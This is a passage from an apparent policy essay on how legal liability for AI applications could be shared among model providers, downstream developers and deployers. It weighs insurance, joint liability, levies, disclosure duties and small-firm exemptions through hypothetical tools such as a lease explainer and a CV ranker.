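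Even when a fault cannot be traced to one company, a law can name who must test the product, answer complaints and compensate people, whoever caused it. *No One to Blame* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic when it lists supply chains among the conditions that make accountability impossible.

### Rules for developers who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what the law should require of developers who modify another company's model. Modification includes fine-tuning and scaffolding, which means writing programs that organise a model's reasoning or pass information between several copies of it. The paper's definition of downstream developers excludes those who use a model unmodified for a specific purpose.

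The simplest invoice reader is probably outside that scope. The CV ranker is harder to place, because a version that extracts facts in one request and ranks applicants in another looks a little like scaffolding. Williams and colleagues also list prompting as an example of a modification, which makes the boundary less clear.

Their concern is that a modification can undo the provider's safety work. They cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safeguards by accident. Modifications can also make a model more capable, often for less than 1% of the original training cost. They compare three responses:

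- **Regulate the downstream developers.** They might have to register, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But the rules would reach thousands of very different businesses, burden small ones most, and require tests that a developer with only API access may be unable to do.
- **Regulate the model providers.** They might have to test how people could modify their models, restrict some changes, vet customers and share information. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. But a provider cannot predict every modification, and it may respond by banning useful ones or monitoring customers more closely. Many of the restrictions would not work for open-weight models.
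- **Add no new regulation.** Governments could clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This is cheap and flexible, but developers can ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for model providers and downstream developers. They say that when governments regulate providers, they should also require them to address risks from modifications to their models. Governments should meanwhile monitor downstream developers and regulate some of them directly if serious risks remain.

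As they sketch it, such a rule would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the developer either had knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. The developer would then have to register and show that the risk had not risen too far or was under control.

The caution is reasonable, because Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of concrete harm from modifications "surprisingly scarce". But the proposal targets dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons. A developer might build a biased CV ranker without removing any safeguards or adding any new ability, so the proposed rule would probably miss it. Rules about particular uses, such as hiring, have to cover such cases.

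### When the developer cannot pay

The threat of liability does less to make developers careful when they have little to lose. Suppose the lease explainer's developer has $10,000, and there is a 5% chance of a fault that costs tenants $60,000. The average harm is $3,000, so a $1,000 check that removed the risk would be worth making. But the developer can lose at most $10,000, or $500 on average, and so has no financial reason to spend $1,000. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) argues that this problem is acute for AI legal services, because a small company can reach thousands of users at little cost. Many such companies also disclaim liability in their terms, and people who use these tools because they can't afford a lawyer can rarely afford to sue.

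Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance. A user who lost money through wrong advice would claim directly from the insurer, without proving fault in court. In their example, an error causes a court to dismiss a user's $5,000 small claim, the insurer compensates the user in full, and the company that gave the advice pays $1,000 of the cost. Companies with fewer errors would pay lower premiums. Insurance could begin with errors that are easy to verify, such as missed filing deadlines.

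For a careful developer, insurance would cost far less than human review. The $3,000 average loss, spread over 10,000 questions a year, comes to 30 cents a question plus the insurer's costs, while having a housing adviser review an answer costs $5. If the tool caused $60,000 of harm every year, the premium would exceed $6 a question, and hiring the adviser might be cheaper. The premium would therefore give the developer a reason to improve the tool, even though the developer could never pay $60,000.

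Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, sees much less potential for insurance to reduce harm from small risks and defective products, where customers already give companies a reason to be careful. That reasoning is weaker for the lease explainer, because a tenant who can't recognise a wrong answer won't take her business elsewhere. But inspecting small firms is expensive. Paying an adviser to read 200 answers would cost an insurer $1,000, a third of the $3,000 it would need just to cover the average loss.

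The main objection to requiring insurance, for now, is that suitable cover may be hard to buy. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through American general liability and professional policies. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, with no replacement cover available from insurers under ordinary state regulation. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many other policies do not mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims. A law that made insurance compulsory before insurers would sell it would shut down careful developers along with careless ones. Until suitable cover is available, a developer should ask the insurer in writing whether a wrong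 answer from the model is covered.

### Joint liability

Another way to protect the tenant is to let her recover the full amount from either company. She would not have to work out whose fault it was, and she could still collect from the provider if the developer could not pay. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes joint liability for AI developers and deployers, with a duty to correct unlawful results quickly. Developers could not use contracts to pass that duty to deployers or users. They could escape liability only by disclosing enough about what went into the system.

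The proposal would give providers a reason to help when a small developer reports a fault, and would stop an indemnity from cancelling the law's effect. The main objection is that the richest company could have to pay for mistakes it could not have prevented. A provider that earned $1,300 from the lease explainer and risked paying $60,000 would probably ban such tools or require their developers to carry insurance.

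A ban would hurt people who have no good alternative. Amir and colleagues describe a passenger whose airline owes him $50. He would not pay a lawyer $500 to recover it, but he might pay $10 for help from an AI tool.

A narrower rule would be better. The provider would share full liability if it had hidden a known fault, failed to act on a credible report or changed the model without warning. Otherwise, it would owe only its own share. The tenant would sometimes go unpaid under this rule, so it works best alongside insurance.

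### Uses that the provider did not foresee

A provider can predict many of the ways a general-purpose model will fail, even though it can't predict everything people will build on it. It may not have anticipated an application that reads hospital letters, but it should know that the model sometimes misreads numbers. It is fair to expect the provider to measure that weakness and publish the results. The developer of that application should have to find out how a misread number would affect a patient.

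A provider's responsibility should grow once it learns how a customer is using its model. If a hospital reports that the model drops decimal points, the provider can no longer claim that it did not foresee the problem. It should investigate, warn other customers and fix the fault if it can. Basing responsibility on knowledge gives providers a reason not to ask what customers are doing, so the law should also hold them responsible for faults that ordinary testing would have revealed.

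### Deployers that ignore the instructions

Suppose the developer of the CV ranker instructs employers to read every application, and an employer reads only the top ten of 300. The employer should bear most of the responsibility, because it knew the rule and could have followed it. The developer might still share some. If it advertises that the ranker cuts ten hours of reading to twenty minutes, its instruction is not a serious one. If its records show that most customers never open the low-ranked CVs, it knows that the safeguard is failing.

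As a practical remedy, the software could make the employer open each CV before rejecting the applicant, and could record how long the CV stayed open. A recruiter could still click through all 300 CVs in a few minutes, but the record would then be evidence against the employer.

The recruiter should not be the only person blamed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the person who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the part that caused the error is not. A recruiter whose employer allows one hour for 300 CVs cannot review them properly.

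### Harm that no company could have found alone

The hardest case is a fault that appears only when reasonable parts are combined, as when the parts of a hiring tool jointly penalise people who worked part-time. Somebody therefore needs a duty to test the combination, and the employer is the obvious choice because only it has the finished system with its own settings. A small employer could pay the CV ranker's developer to run the test, and the model provider would have to answer questions about the results. An employer that had the system tested properly and missed the problem would deserve little blame, but the rejected applicants would still have lost a chance of work.

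Hilbert suggests three models for compensating people when causes are hard to separate. American law on polluted sites makes each contributor liable for its share of the clean-up unless it can show otherwise. A tax on every dose of vaccine pays for a compensation fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must contribute to pooled insurance. Hilbert intends such schemes to supplement liability for fault, not replace it.

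A levy on model APIs could raise a useful amount. Businesses spent about $12.5 billion on them in 2025, by Tully and colleagues' estimate, so a 1% levy would have raised $125 million. The main objection is that careful companies would pay for careless ones. Token use is also a poor measure of danger. The lease explainer's developer would pay $13 a year on a $1,300 bill, however many tenants the program misled, while the developer of a harmless program that summarises old newspapers might pay thousands. People running open-weight models on their own computers would pay nothing. Higher rates for high-stakes uses would help, but someone would have to check what each application did.

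### Sharing information

Every way of dividing responsibility requires companies to share more information with one another. The developer needs to know how often the model fails, and the provider needs reports of failures in use. Cen and colleagues argue that mapping the links between companies would help regulators see where to intervene.

Financial regulation offers a precedent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes British rules that require financial firms to get promises from their service providers, including disclosure of serious problems and access for auditors. Because every regulated firm had to ask for these promises, suppliers began to offer standard terms for the whole sector. A lone developer could not negotiate such terms, but could benefit if regulators required them for hiring tools.

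Companies will object that the information is confidential, and some of it could help attackers. A larger practical problem is that they may send hundreds of pages that nobody reads. A short, useful minimum would be error rates on common kinds of document, known failures, notice of changes and the address of someone who answers reports.

Disclosure does not help a tenant who has to prove a fault in court. Hilbert supports a presumption that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, which the company could rebut by showing that it took enough care. This is fair to a provider that holds the test results, but it would be harsh on a developer who had to prove that someone else's model was sound. Each company should therefore answer only for the parts it controls.

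### Exemptions for small firms

Williams and colleagues warn that fixed compliance costs burden small companies most and could drive some out of the market. If a set of documents costs $20,000 to prepare, a large software company can easily afford it, but the lease explainer may never earn that much. Losing small developers would also leave more of the market to the model providers.

The objection to exempting small firms is that a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One person could sell a CV ranker that sorts 300,000 applicants a year, while a company with fifty employees might use AI only to read its own invoices. An exemption based on headcount would cover the person selling the CV ranker but not the company. Large companies could also qualify for the exemption by putting a risky product in a small subsidiary.

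It would be better to base the duties on what the application does and how many people it affects, and to reduce paperwork before reducing testing. A small developer could keep a two-page record instead of a full quality management system, but should still have to test whether the CV ranker treats similar applicants alike. Most of the cost of that test is in writing realistic CVs. A regulator could pay for that once and share the CVs with every developer, keeping some back so that nobody can tune a product to pass.
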